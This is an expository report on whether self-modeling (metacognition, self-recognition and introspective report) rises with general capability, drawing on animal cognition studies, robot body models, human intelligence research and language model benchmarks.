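# Does Self-Modeling Track General Capability in Animals and Machines?

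## What self-modeling and general capability mean, and how they are measured

A self-model is information that a system holds about its own body, abilities, behavior or internal states and uses to guide what it does or says. For example, someone who writes a shopping list because they know they will forget the milk is using a self-model. General capability is whatever good performance on many different tasks has in common. This report asks whether the two go together, so that a more intelligent animal or machine is, for that reason, better at recognizing itself, judging what it knows and reporting its internal states. Psychologists have studied versions of this question for decades in people, monkeys, apes, crows, dolphins and fish. In the last few years, computer scientists have begun studying it in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text.

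"Self-awareness", the term people often use when discussing this question, covers several abilities, and someone can have one without the others. For example, a student who recognizes herself in the mirror may not know which of her exam answers are wrong.

Judging one's own knowledge is part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. Uncertainty monitoring, or telling which of one's own judgments are likely to be wrong, is the part that can be studied without language. A subject shows it by declining a hard trial, betting little on a doubtful answer or looking for missing information.

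Recognizing oneself means picking out a body, an image, a text or a pattern of behavior as one's own. In animals, the usual case is mirror self-recognition, which means treating one's reflection as an image of oneself. The usual test is the mark test, which checks whether an animal uses a mirror to find a mark on a part of its body that it cannot see directly. The nearest equivalents for a language model are identifying which model it is, telling its own writing from another's, and describing habits it acquired in training.

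Reporting internal states means correctly describing what is going on inside oneself. Such reports are hard to check because a subject can often work out the right answer from outside evidence, as any observer could. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an observer with the same outside evidence could not reach equally well. Language models offer an unusual opportunity to test for it because an experimenter can read and alter their activations, the numbers passed between a neural network's layers while it processes an input. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a pattern representing a known concept to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything.

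Research on language models already divides along roughly these lines. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) cover awareness of knowledge limits, introspection, and awareness of one's own behavior under separate headings. They also complain that many papers use "metacognition" to mean only that a model reviews and revises its draft.

Self-modeling is a functional ability, and none of these abilities settles whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, describe two views of what an animal does when it declines a hard test. On one view, metacognition proper requires the animal to represent its own knowledge as knowledge. This takes a second-order representation, which is a representation of one of the system's own representations rather than of the world. On the other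 view, a feeling of doubt that steers behavior is enough. They credit Perner with the point that behavior hardly distinguishes an animal that is uncertain from one that knows it is uncertain. Even proof of a second-order representation would show only how a system handles information, not whether any experience goes with it. Mirror tests and verbal reports also leave this open. An animal might match a reflection to its own movements without experiencing anything, and a language model has been trained on so many human descriptions of inner life that it could produce a fluent one whether or not it had any experience.

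### Estimating general capability

Researchers infer general capability from performance on many tests. The standard method goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a number called g, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. In human test batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that a single thing in the head causes it, which is not. The same pattern would appear if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities, or if separate abilities helped one another develop.

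Researchers measure general ability within an animal species as they do in humans, by giving each mouse or pigeon several different tasks and looking for a common factor in the scores. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that in mice the first factor accounts for 38 to 43% of the variance across five learning tasks, and most birds tested so far show a similar pattern. Song sparrows are an exception, because their scores yielded two factors and some tasks were unrelated to the first. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, gives a range of 30 to 60% across animal studies. It also relays the criticisms that the estimate depends on which tasks are used, and that several tasks may draw on one mechanism, such as learning by association, in which case the common factor measures only that mechanism. Poirier, Kozlovsky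 and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, add that reducing many scores to a few can hide genetic links that appear when researchers analyze the tasks separately.

A battery of this kind ranks mice only against other mice. To compare species, researchers long relied on brain size, either absolute or relative to the body. In 2014, MacLean, Hare and colleagues checked this proxy against behavior in *The Evolution of Self-Control*. They tested 567 animals from 36 species on one or both of two tasks that measure the ability to hold back an obvious but useless response. In the A-not-B task, an animal found food in container A three times in a row, then watched the experimenter put the food in A and move it to B. The animal failed if it still searched in A. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach around into an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenter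 then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and over ten trials the animal had to keep reaching around instead of bumping into the clear wall in front of the food.

Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.53 across the 23 species that took both. Absolute brain volume accounted for 43 to 60% of the differences between species on the cylinder task and on the combined score, but brain volume corrected for body size accounted for only 3% of the differences in the combined score. Among primates, the scores also correlated with field reports of innovation, tool use and social learning, which suggests that the two tasks measure something broader than restraint on the cylinder task. But the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain in the sample, came last on the A-not-B task.

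The sample is another problem, since 23 of the 36 species were primates. A later reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates*, found that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the A-not-B task, and it treats the link with brain size as exclusive to them. That goes a little too far, because MacLean and colleagues did find the link among their 13 non-primate species on the cylinder task, though not on A-not-B. The evidence from birds is harder to dismiss. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that crows and their relatives match great apes at this sort of restraint with much smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that absolute brain size may therefore not be the best predictor across distantly related groups. It also distinguishes holding back a movement from self-control in the fuller sense, giving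 up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of “self-control”* praises the 2014 database but argues that it gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Brain volume is usable for ranking primates but doubtful for comparing, say, a monkey with a crow.

When the subjects are language models, the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In these tests, the common factor looks very large. Krakauer gathered scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, and among the 19 with complete results on a set of five benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Other estimates of the factor's size are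 lower. Krakauer cites an analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%, and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organization Epoch AI, found about half using benchmarks created since 2023.

One reason to distrust the highest figures is that models, unlike a random sample of people, are each built to beat the last. Early models therefore score lower than later ones on almost everything, and pooling them inflates the correlations. To address this, Krakauer split the data into periods and used four benchmarks within each. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer grants that four models are far too few to establish a decline. If the decline is real,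 though, "more capable" is ceasing to mean one thing for the newest models.

Epoch AI also asked why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. After removing that dimension, it found a weaker second component, of borderline significance, that favored models good at acting as computer-using agents and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. One dimension may dominate because a single deep ability improves all the others, or because developers improve many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, though the second component slightly favors separate abilities. The difference matters much more for self-modeling, because if abilities are separate and each takes deliberate work to develop, a capable system may never have a self-model unless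 someone trains for it or some other ability depends on it.

The most convenient single number for a language model is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

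C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, about 145, but a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

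All this assumes that one number can describe a model, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, says is "of course not the case". The paper's statistical model still predicts scores well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on a visual one. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models get low values and that developers can inflate a model's value by training toward particular benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on modeling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. The index is therefore decent evidence that one model is more capable than another, but poor evidence of how much more.

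There is no accepted scale for comparing a raven, a chimpanzee and a language model, so whether self-modeling rises with capability must be studied separately among people, among species and among models.

### Three readings of "comes reliably with"

If more capable systems do tend to have better self-models, this could mean at least three things. Capability might *require* a self-model, because a system uses it to do well across many tasks and could not do so without it. Capability might *guarantee* a self-model, because whatever makes a system good at many tasks also produces one, whether or not the system needs it. Or the two might merely *correlate*, rising together on average with exceptions in both directions.

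Saying that high capability requires a self-model is logically the same as saying that high capability guarantees one. Both mean that every highly capable system has a self-model, and one highly capable system without a self-model would refute both. The two claims differ in what causes what, and only an intervention can distinguish them. If an experimenter damages a system's self-model and the system performs as well as before, its capability did not require the self-model, though becoming capable may still have produced it as a by-product. If developers make an AI system better at everything else and its self-model does not improve, that counts against a guarantee that better capability brings a better self-model. This result is compatible with a requirement, because some modest self-model may be necessary and the system may already have had it.

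A correlation is harder to refute, since a single highly capable animal that fails a test is weak evidence against it. A flat or falling trend across a wide range of systems would count against it, provided the measure of self-modeling does not itself rise with task skill. A rising trend can also mislead, because larger language models often get more elaborate post-training, the training that follows text prediction and shapes a model into an assistant. If post-training teaches a model to talk about itself, self-reports will improve along with capability even though capability isn't the cause.

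An animal with modest general capability and a good self-model would weaken the correlation between the two. It would not refute the claim that general capability requires a self-model, or the claim that it guarantees one, because neither says that only capable systems have self-models. Failed tests are harder to interpret than passed ones. An animal may fail a mark test because it does not care about marks, and a language model may deny having internal states because its developer trained it to, so a failed test does not by itself show that a self-model is missing.

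### Monitoring, control and the measures built on them

Of the three abilities, judging one's own knowledge has the most developed theory of measurement. Much of it starts from Nelson and Narens (1990), who split cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level does the task, and the meta-level contains a model of the object-level. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls this model a mental simulation. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. When someone learns French vocabulary from cards, the object-level memorizes the words, monitoring produces the sense that they haven't yet learned *parapluie*, and control sends them back to that card.

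Either of the two flows can work without the other. A system may register that an answer is shaky and keep it anyway, or it may withdraw answers by a fixed policy, regardless of which ones are shaky. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is a test for language models built around this possibility. After each multiple-choice answer, the model must choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet on it. Of 20 models, five kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although all its answers on four of the five tasks were correct. This behavior alone doesn't show whether such a model fails to monitor itself or monitors itself and ignores the result.

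Another problem with animal tests is that a monkey that declines hard trials may have learned only that certain pictures tend to go unrewarded. Explanations like this, based on learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards, are called associative accounts. They apply to any test an animal can practice.

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) separate three quantities for scoring the confidence a subject expresses through a rating, a bet or a withdrawal. Metacognitive *bias* is how confident the subject is overall, whether right or wrong. Metacognitive *sensitivity* is how well its confidence or withdrawals separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Metacognitive *efficiency* is sensitivity relative to what the subject's task performance would allow.

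Cacioli's main score measures sensitivity. It is the share of wrong answers that a subject withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. The example below applies the score to two imaginary subjects, X and Y, who each answer 100 questions.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Right answers withdrawn | 10 (17%) | 5 (6%) |
| Wrong answers withdrawn | 30 (75%) | 3 (30%) |
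| Gap between withdrawal rates | 58 points | 24 points |
| Answers left standing | 50 right, 10 wrong | 85 right, 7 wrong |
| Accuracy of answers left standing | 83% | 92% |

X is much better at catching its own mistakes, but Y is the better choice for anyone who needs reliable answers, because its remaining answers are more numerous and more accurate. Y makes few mistakes, so missing most of them matters little. Real models can also rank differently on accuracy and on catching their own mistakes. In Cacioli's battery, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy, leaving aside the anomalous R1, and ninth for the gap, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for the gap.

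The gap, however, mixes sensitivity with bias. A subject that never withdraws anything gets a gap of zero no matter how well it senses its errors, and Y, with only eight withdrawals, may simply be reluctant to withdraw. If subjects give graded confidence ratings, the analyst can avoid this problem by drawing the line between "confident" and "unsure" at every possible point and combining the results. The resulting measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no sensitivity.

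Even this measure depends on how good the subject is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who guesses at random between two options. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the subject has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. As skill at the task rises, right and wrong answers are increasingly based on different evidence, which raises the limit on how much a subject can know about its own errors. On an uncorrected measure, more capable subjects will therefore tend to look better at judging themselves even if their self-monitoring is no better.

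The usual correction comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a reading of noisy evidence. Its measure of task skill, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence produced by two kinds of stimulus, in units of the noise. Given a subject's d′, the theory predicts how well an ideal self-monitor's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Analysts then use the subject's actual confidence data to work out meta-d′, the d′ an ideal self-monitor would need to produce those data. Both are in the same units, so their ratio, meta-d′/d′, measures the subject's efficiency. A value of 1 means that the subject's confidence reflects all the evidence that went into its answers, and a value of 0.7 means that it reflects 70% of it.

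The ratio has drawn a good deal of criticism, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compared it with other measures and found none clearly better. All the uncorrected measures depended strongly on task performance. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that even the ratio depends somewhat on task skill and that, with the usual number of trials, the same person can get quite different values on retesting. So small differences in efficiency between two subjects deserve little weight.

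X and Y show another way it can mislead. If each question had two options and neither subject favored one of them, Y's d′ would be about 2.6 and its meta-d′ about 2.3, an efficiency of roughly 0.9. X's d′ would be about 0.5 and its meta-d′ about 2.7, an efficiency above 5, when an ideal self-monitor scores 1. This doesn't mean X has beaten the ideal, because the calculation assumes questions of roughly equal difficulty, and X's results look like those of someone facing a mixture of easy and hard ones. A subject who knew 50 answers and guessed the rest from five options would also get about 60 right, and could catch every mistake by noticing which questions it had guessed. Experimenters who show people faint patterns on a screen can hold difficulty steady, but a list of general-knowledge questions put to a language model usually mixes easy ones with hard ones, so an efficiency computed from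 it may mostly reflect the mixture.

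## The argument that a capable agent must model itself

Good measures can show whether self-modeling rises with general capability, but they cannot explain why it would. One explanation is an argument with four premises:

1. A capable agent must predict the results of its actions.
2. Prediction requires information about the agent's own body, skills and knowledge.
3. A wider range of tasks requires more of this information.
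4. Information that an agent uses in this way becomes available for monitoring and report.

For example, someone deciding whether to carry a sofa upstairs alone has to foresee how it will go, which depends on their strength as well as the sofa's weight. If they also drive, cook and do their own accounts, they need to know their limits at those things too. And if a friend asks why they want help, they can mention their bad back. If the premises are true, capability requires a self-model, and a more capable agent needs a better one, but the later premises are less secure than the earlier ones.

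### Does acting well require prediction?

Anticipating a problem usually works better than reacting to it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow, which generates extra heat when it feels cold air on its skin instead of waiting for its blood to cool. The paper is the source of the good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

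In the theorem, a regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower. The system is in some state s, the regulator takes an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule, h, that assigns exactly one action, r = h(s), to each state s.

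The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy by using one action more and the other less, in whichever direction makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, so it was not optimal. Any actions an optimal regulator mixes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

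Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because it assigns an action to each state of the system. This sense of "model" is so weak that a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19°C and off above it has one. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a critical blog post, points out that a regulator that copied its input would also have one, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues note in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would count. Some people have nevertheless cited the theorem as evidence of machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that a thermostat has this kind of model too, and nobody thinks thermostats are conscious.

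The theorem also leaves a gap on self-modeling, because the model it describes is of the system under control. The thermostat's rule is about the room, not the thermostat. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as new information arrives. The beliefs are about the environment even when the regulator controls its own temperature, so this later theorem does not show that a regulator that controls itself needs a model of itself. The beliefs may also be trivial. The theorem covers a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, but also a doorstop, which an observer can interpret as always believing that the door is in an acceptable position.

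Richens and colleagues prove a result that comes much closer to what the argument needs. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one place and then another. It succeeds at each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices, an observer can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

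√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues, since a competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose an action has a particular result half the time. If the agent is perfect, we can estimate that probability from its choices to within 0.1 if it can handle goals of 51 steps, and to within 0.05 if it can handle goals of 201 steps. So an agent that is good at long tasks must have learned how its environment responds to it, whatever its design.

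Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent pursuing only immediate results can do its job perfectly even when nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This is consistent with the many simple robots and simulated creatures that perform a single task with no apparent model. Acting well therefore requires prediction when tasks are long and varied, but not in every case.

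### Body, skills and knowledge

The information in this theorem describes what happens when the agent acts, so if the agent has a body, some of the information is about that body. A robot arm that can predict where its hand will go when its elbow motor turns has, in effect, learned the length of its forearm. Animals need similar information. In *The Thief in the Mirror*, de Waal (2008) relays the point that any animal must have some sense of self to find its way around.

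The argument that a capable agent must model its own skills is weaker. Richens and colleagues imagine a maintenance robot that can repair a faulty machine or fetch an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the robot's repair is to work, so a robot that chooses well across many machines behaves as if it knew how good it was at repairs. But it may only have learned to fetch an engineer for certain types of machine. This associative explanation fits the robot as well as it fits a monkey that skips hard trials.

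The theorem gives little support to the idea that an agent needs to know what it knows, because it assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and so never has to check whether it has missed something. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, for which tracking their own ignorance is useful. Even then, an agent might store only that there is a 60% chance of food in the left-hand tube. That belief about the tube is enough to make it look before choosing, without any second-order representation.

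### Robots that learn their own bodies

*Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) explains that manufacturers ship industrial robots with a fixed model of their bodies. These robots have a self-model in the functional sense, but engineers built it in. The review also describes machines that work out their own structure, including a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built in 2006.

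That robot had eight motorized joints and began with no model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models that might explain the result. It chose its next movement by looking for one on which the models' predictions differed most, and repeated the cycle 16 times. It found the right body plan in 13 of 30 runs, while two versions that moved at random found it in 7 and 8. When part of a leg came off, the robot revised its model and used the new one to find another way of walking.

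Later work from Lipson's group shows why a wider range of tasks can require a fuller self-model. A robot that can predict only the position of its hand can reach for a ball on an empty table. In a crowded space, it also has to predict where its elbow will be. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict whether a given point in space would be inside the robot's body at a given set of joint angles. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, and the robot used it to touch a target while steering its whole arm around an obstacle.

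But a fuller self-model can be small, and a machine does not have to be clever to have one. Chen and colleagues used five depth cameras, and their model took up 1.1 megabytes. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one ordinary camera and a model of 333 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photos. Their robot arm learned its shape from images of itself moving, then used the model to trace a spiral in the air and avoid obstacles. When the experimenters swapped in a bent part, the images no longer matched the model's predictions, and retraining on new images restored the match.

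*Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) notes that the method relied on clean outlines of the robot against a white background. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), Chen and Tan, from a different group, found that a self-model can produce accurate images of a robot and still mispredict the position of its hand. They compared two models of a robot arm that differed only in the positions of the joint axes. The models' images were about equally accurate, but one model's errors in predicting the hand's position were 13.7 times larger than the other's. Still, their best model predicted a real arm's hand position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard engineering model. These robots can do little besides move, so a good model of one's own body does not require general capability, though general capability might still require a good self-model.

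A better test is to vary the range of tasks and see whether the self-model changes. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) compares robots trained on one task with robots trained on a changing series of tasks. The robots with varied tasks developed a group of network units that stayed much more stable as they learned, and damaging this group made the robots perform worse. The researchers call the group self-like because a robot's self is the most constant part of its experience. The result is suggestive at best, because gravity and the floor are also constant, and stability alone can't show that these units hold information about the robot.

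### From using information to reporting it

The last premise is the weakest. Monitoring follows fairly easily from prediction, since a robot that predicts its own movements can notice damage by comparing the prediction with what happens. Reporting takes something more, because people catch balls using information about their own arms that they could not put into words. Chen and colleagues can display their robot's body model on a screen, but the researchers have to look at it and describe it themselves.

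Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, applies the argument from control to attention. Attention means giving some information more influence than the rest over what happens next. *The attention schema theory* argues that a brain has to control its own attention, that efficient control needs an internal model, and that the brain therefore almost certainly has a simplified model of its attention, called an attention schema. This is analogous to the body schema, the model the brain uses to control an arm. The attention schema would be a second-order representation, but *Illusionism Big and Small* explains that it would not be an explicit thought such as "I am now paying attention to the apple". So even if the theory is right, a brain could have the model without being able to describe it accurately.

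Several groups have tested the theory by building attention schemas into neural networks. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes an agent that used a movable spotlight of attention to track a ball through visual noise and catch it with a paddle. Earlier researchers had built in a schema that recorded where the spotlight was. The 2024 study found that an agent with some spare resources could learn to track its attention without a built-in schema. This is some evidence that an agent can develop a self-model, though only a very small one, by learning a task.

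In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) studied how neural networks interact. They trained networks to distinguish two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had an attention schema, meaning they were trained to predict their own attention, and this prediction counted for 5% of the training objective. The researchers then showed each network another network's attention patterns, half of them scrambled, and trained it to pick out the real ones. Networks with an attention schema were better at this, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to judge. Pairs with schemas were also better at painting a scene together, which required each to predict the other.

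The benefit was specific to tasks that involved another network's attention, and it did not come from the extra machinery alone. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported preliminary gains of the same kind in groups of agents. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports broader gains, including better performance on noisy data and on several tasks at once. But its added module both models and controls attention, so the gains may not come from self-modeling.

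Farrell and colleagues also describe an experiment in which networks that learned to predict their own inner activity became simpler as a result, presumably because simple activity is easier to predict. This may be why networks with schemas were easier for others to judge. A network can also get better at predicting itself by becoming simpler, which need not make it more capable.

### Other minds or heavy bodies

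If self-models help mainly with understanding others, self-modeling may depend more on social life than on general capability. Gordon Gallup, who invented the mark test, suggested that the ability to recognize oneself in a mirror goes with the ability to take another's point of view. De Waal cites supporting evidence from children, who begin to take others' perspectives at about the age when they first pass the mark test. The two abilities remain linked even after researchers control for age. He also argues that mirror self-recognition is of little use in itself and matters only as a sign of other abilities, since animals without it cope perfectly well with pools of water.

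Many mammals monitor their behavior, for example by holding back an unsuitable response. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) argues that great apes also monitor their decisions, and can notice that they lack information and go and get it. Fruit grows in patches that dominant animals can monopolize, so a subordinate ape gains by working out what its rivals have seen. He proposes that apes came to do this by attributing to rivals the states they were already monitoring in themselves.

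His best evidence is an experiment by Karg and colleagues. Chimpanzees first learned that they could see through the screen lid of one box but not through the solid lid of another. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzees, who could see the food through holes underneath. A human competitor looked at the lids from the chimpanzees' original angle. The chimpanzees took into account that the human could see through the screen, which they could have known only from their own earlier view. But they may have remembered only that the lid was see-through, and not anything about their own seeing.

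In *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception*, Povinelli and Cant (1995) argue that existing theories of primate intelligence do not explain why only great apes and humans seem to have a concept of self, and they trace that concept to climbing. A small monkey can run along a branch without bending it much, but a heavy ape bends or breaks the branches it grabs, so it has to plan its route around the effects of its own weight. Discover's *The Tarzan Syndrome* notes that this explanation makes the solitary orangutan, not the sociable chimpanzee, the key species.

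Under the climbing hypothesis, self-conception is rather like the robots' body models in that it solves a particular problem of movement. Evidence from great apes alone can't distinguish this hypothesis from the social one. Great apes share an ancestor that may have been a heavy animal that climbed and also competed hard for fruit, so more distantly related animals are a better test.

### What the argument predicts

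If the argument is right, body models should be common in animals that move flexibly, whether or not they are clever. Uncertainty monitoring should be best in species that face many kinds of decision, can decline or look again, and suffer serious harm from mistakes. Mirror self-recognition is harder to predict from capability, since few tasks need it. If the social hypothesis is right, mirror self-recognition should appear in species that are good at taking others' perspectives. Tomasello adds that overloading an ape's self-monitoring should make it worse at predicting others. If the climbing hypothesis is right, orangutans should recognize themselves and small monkeys should not, and a dolphin that passed the mark test would need a different explanation.

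A language model that answers one question at a time is much like Richens and colleagues' agent with only immediate goals, and has little need to predict the results of its actions. A model that spends hours on a software project is more like their maintenance robot, because it has to decide which parts to attempt, what to check and when to ask for help. Its judgments about its own likely errors should therefore improve as it gets better at long tasks, especially if its training penalizes wasted effort. The argument gives no comparable reason to expect a model to notice a concept that an experimenter has planted in its activations, because hardly any ordinary task depends on noticing one. If more capable models turn out to be better at this, the improvement is more likely to come from post-training or to be a by-product of some other ability.

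## How closely self-knowledge goes with intelligence in humans

Humans are the only species in which researchers have measured both self-knowledge and intelligence in thousands of individuals. The broadest summary is a 2018 meta-analysis by Ohtani and Hisasaka, who pooled 149 samples from 118 articles on metacognition, intelligence and academic performance. Metacognition correlated weakly with both intelligence and academic performance. It also predicted academic performance after they controlled for intelligence, so among equally intelligent people, those with better metacognition tended to do better academically.

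The average is weak, but results differ greatly depending on how researchers measure metacognition. In *理科教育用メタ認知測定尺度の再考*, a Japanese study of questionnaires for science teaching, Harada, Hisasaka and colleagues (2020) distinguish on-line from off-line methods. On-line methods record what people do during a task, for example by having them think aloud. Off-line methods ask people about their thinking before or afterwards, usually in a questionnaire. In Ohtani and Hisasaka's data, on-line measures correlated with academic performance at 0.53 and off-line measures at 0.23. For self-report tests alone, de Araujo, Gomes and Jelihovschi (2025) give the figure as 0.19 in *Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report*. The correlation between questionnaires and intelligence is weaker still, at 0.13 according to Double (2025) in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*,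 which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people.

### Questionnaires and observed strategies

A typical questionnaire asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I know when I am performing well". To answer accurately, they must already know how good their self-knowledge is. Double gave an eight-item questionnaire to 179 adults who, about four weeks earlier, had done 12 puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test. Those who rated themselves as better self-monitors had done slightly worse on the puzzles (r = −0.23). They had also been more confident on a separate visual task.

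Harada and colleagues gave three questionnaires to 131 pupils at one school. The scores barely correlated with the pupils' results in a national science test (0.02 to 0.04) but correlated at 0.30 to 0.37 with a measure of narcissism. A high score on such a questionnaire may therefore reflect a high opinion of oneself more than accurate self-knowledge.

Measures of metacognition based on observed strategies overlap with skill at the task. Someone who plans an essay, spots a hole in the argument and repairs it is using metacognition, but also showing skill at writing essays. De Araujo and colleagues gave 264 Brazilian students and graduates a test in which they chose the sentences a writer would need for a given purpose and looked for mistakes in a finished text. The main score predicted results in the national university entrance exam fairly well, but a good reader would do well on both even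 with poor self-knowledge. The test also asked people whether their own choices were right. A separate score based on these judgments did not predict exam results, but it measured only how often people thought they were right, regardless of whether they were.

### Confidence and intelligence

Confidence ratings avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare each rating with the answer it refers to. But crude comparisons can still mislead. People with the least skill in a subject tend to overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern can appear even when ability and self-knowledge are unrelated. If every student in a class predicts a mark of 70 without knowing anything about their own ability, the student who gets 40 will seem to have much poorer self-knowledge than the one who gets 72. Skilled people can be overconfident too. Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue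 Introduction*, cite tournament chess players who overrate themselves despite years of feedback, and argue that metacognition and intelligence are related but distinct.

Double's visual task allowed a better comparison because it measured metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′), which corrects for task skill. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds, chose the fuller one and rated their confidence. The program adjusted the difficulty during the task so that everyone made mistakes at a similar rate. Efficiency had almost no correlation with Raven's scores (r = −0.02). With 179 people, that result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.17 to 0.13. Efficiency is also measured noisily, which pulls correlations toward zero, so a modest link between the underlying abilities could still exist, though a strong one is unlikely.

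The result was different for the 87 participants who judged their answers to the Raven's puzzles themselves. Better solvers were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.47 on two measures. Being good at reasoning may help people judge their own reasoning. But neither measure corrects for task skill, and the puzzles get harder as the test goes on, so a good solver may simply have noticed that the last few were difficult.

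Other studies also give little sign of a strong link. *Students With High Metacognition Are Favourable Towards Individualism When Anxious* found that students' problem-solving was not related to their metacognitive efficiency or to their answers on a questionnaire. *The Contribution of Executive Functions to Academic Achievement in Gifted Children* (2026) found that high-achieving gifted children were better than other children who did well at school at planning and reading comprehension, but not at metacognition. Since both groups were high achievers, this comparison could easily miss a difference in the wider population.

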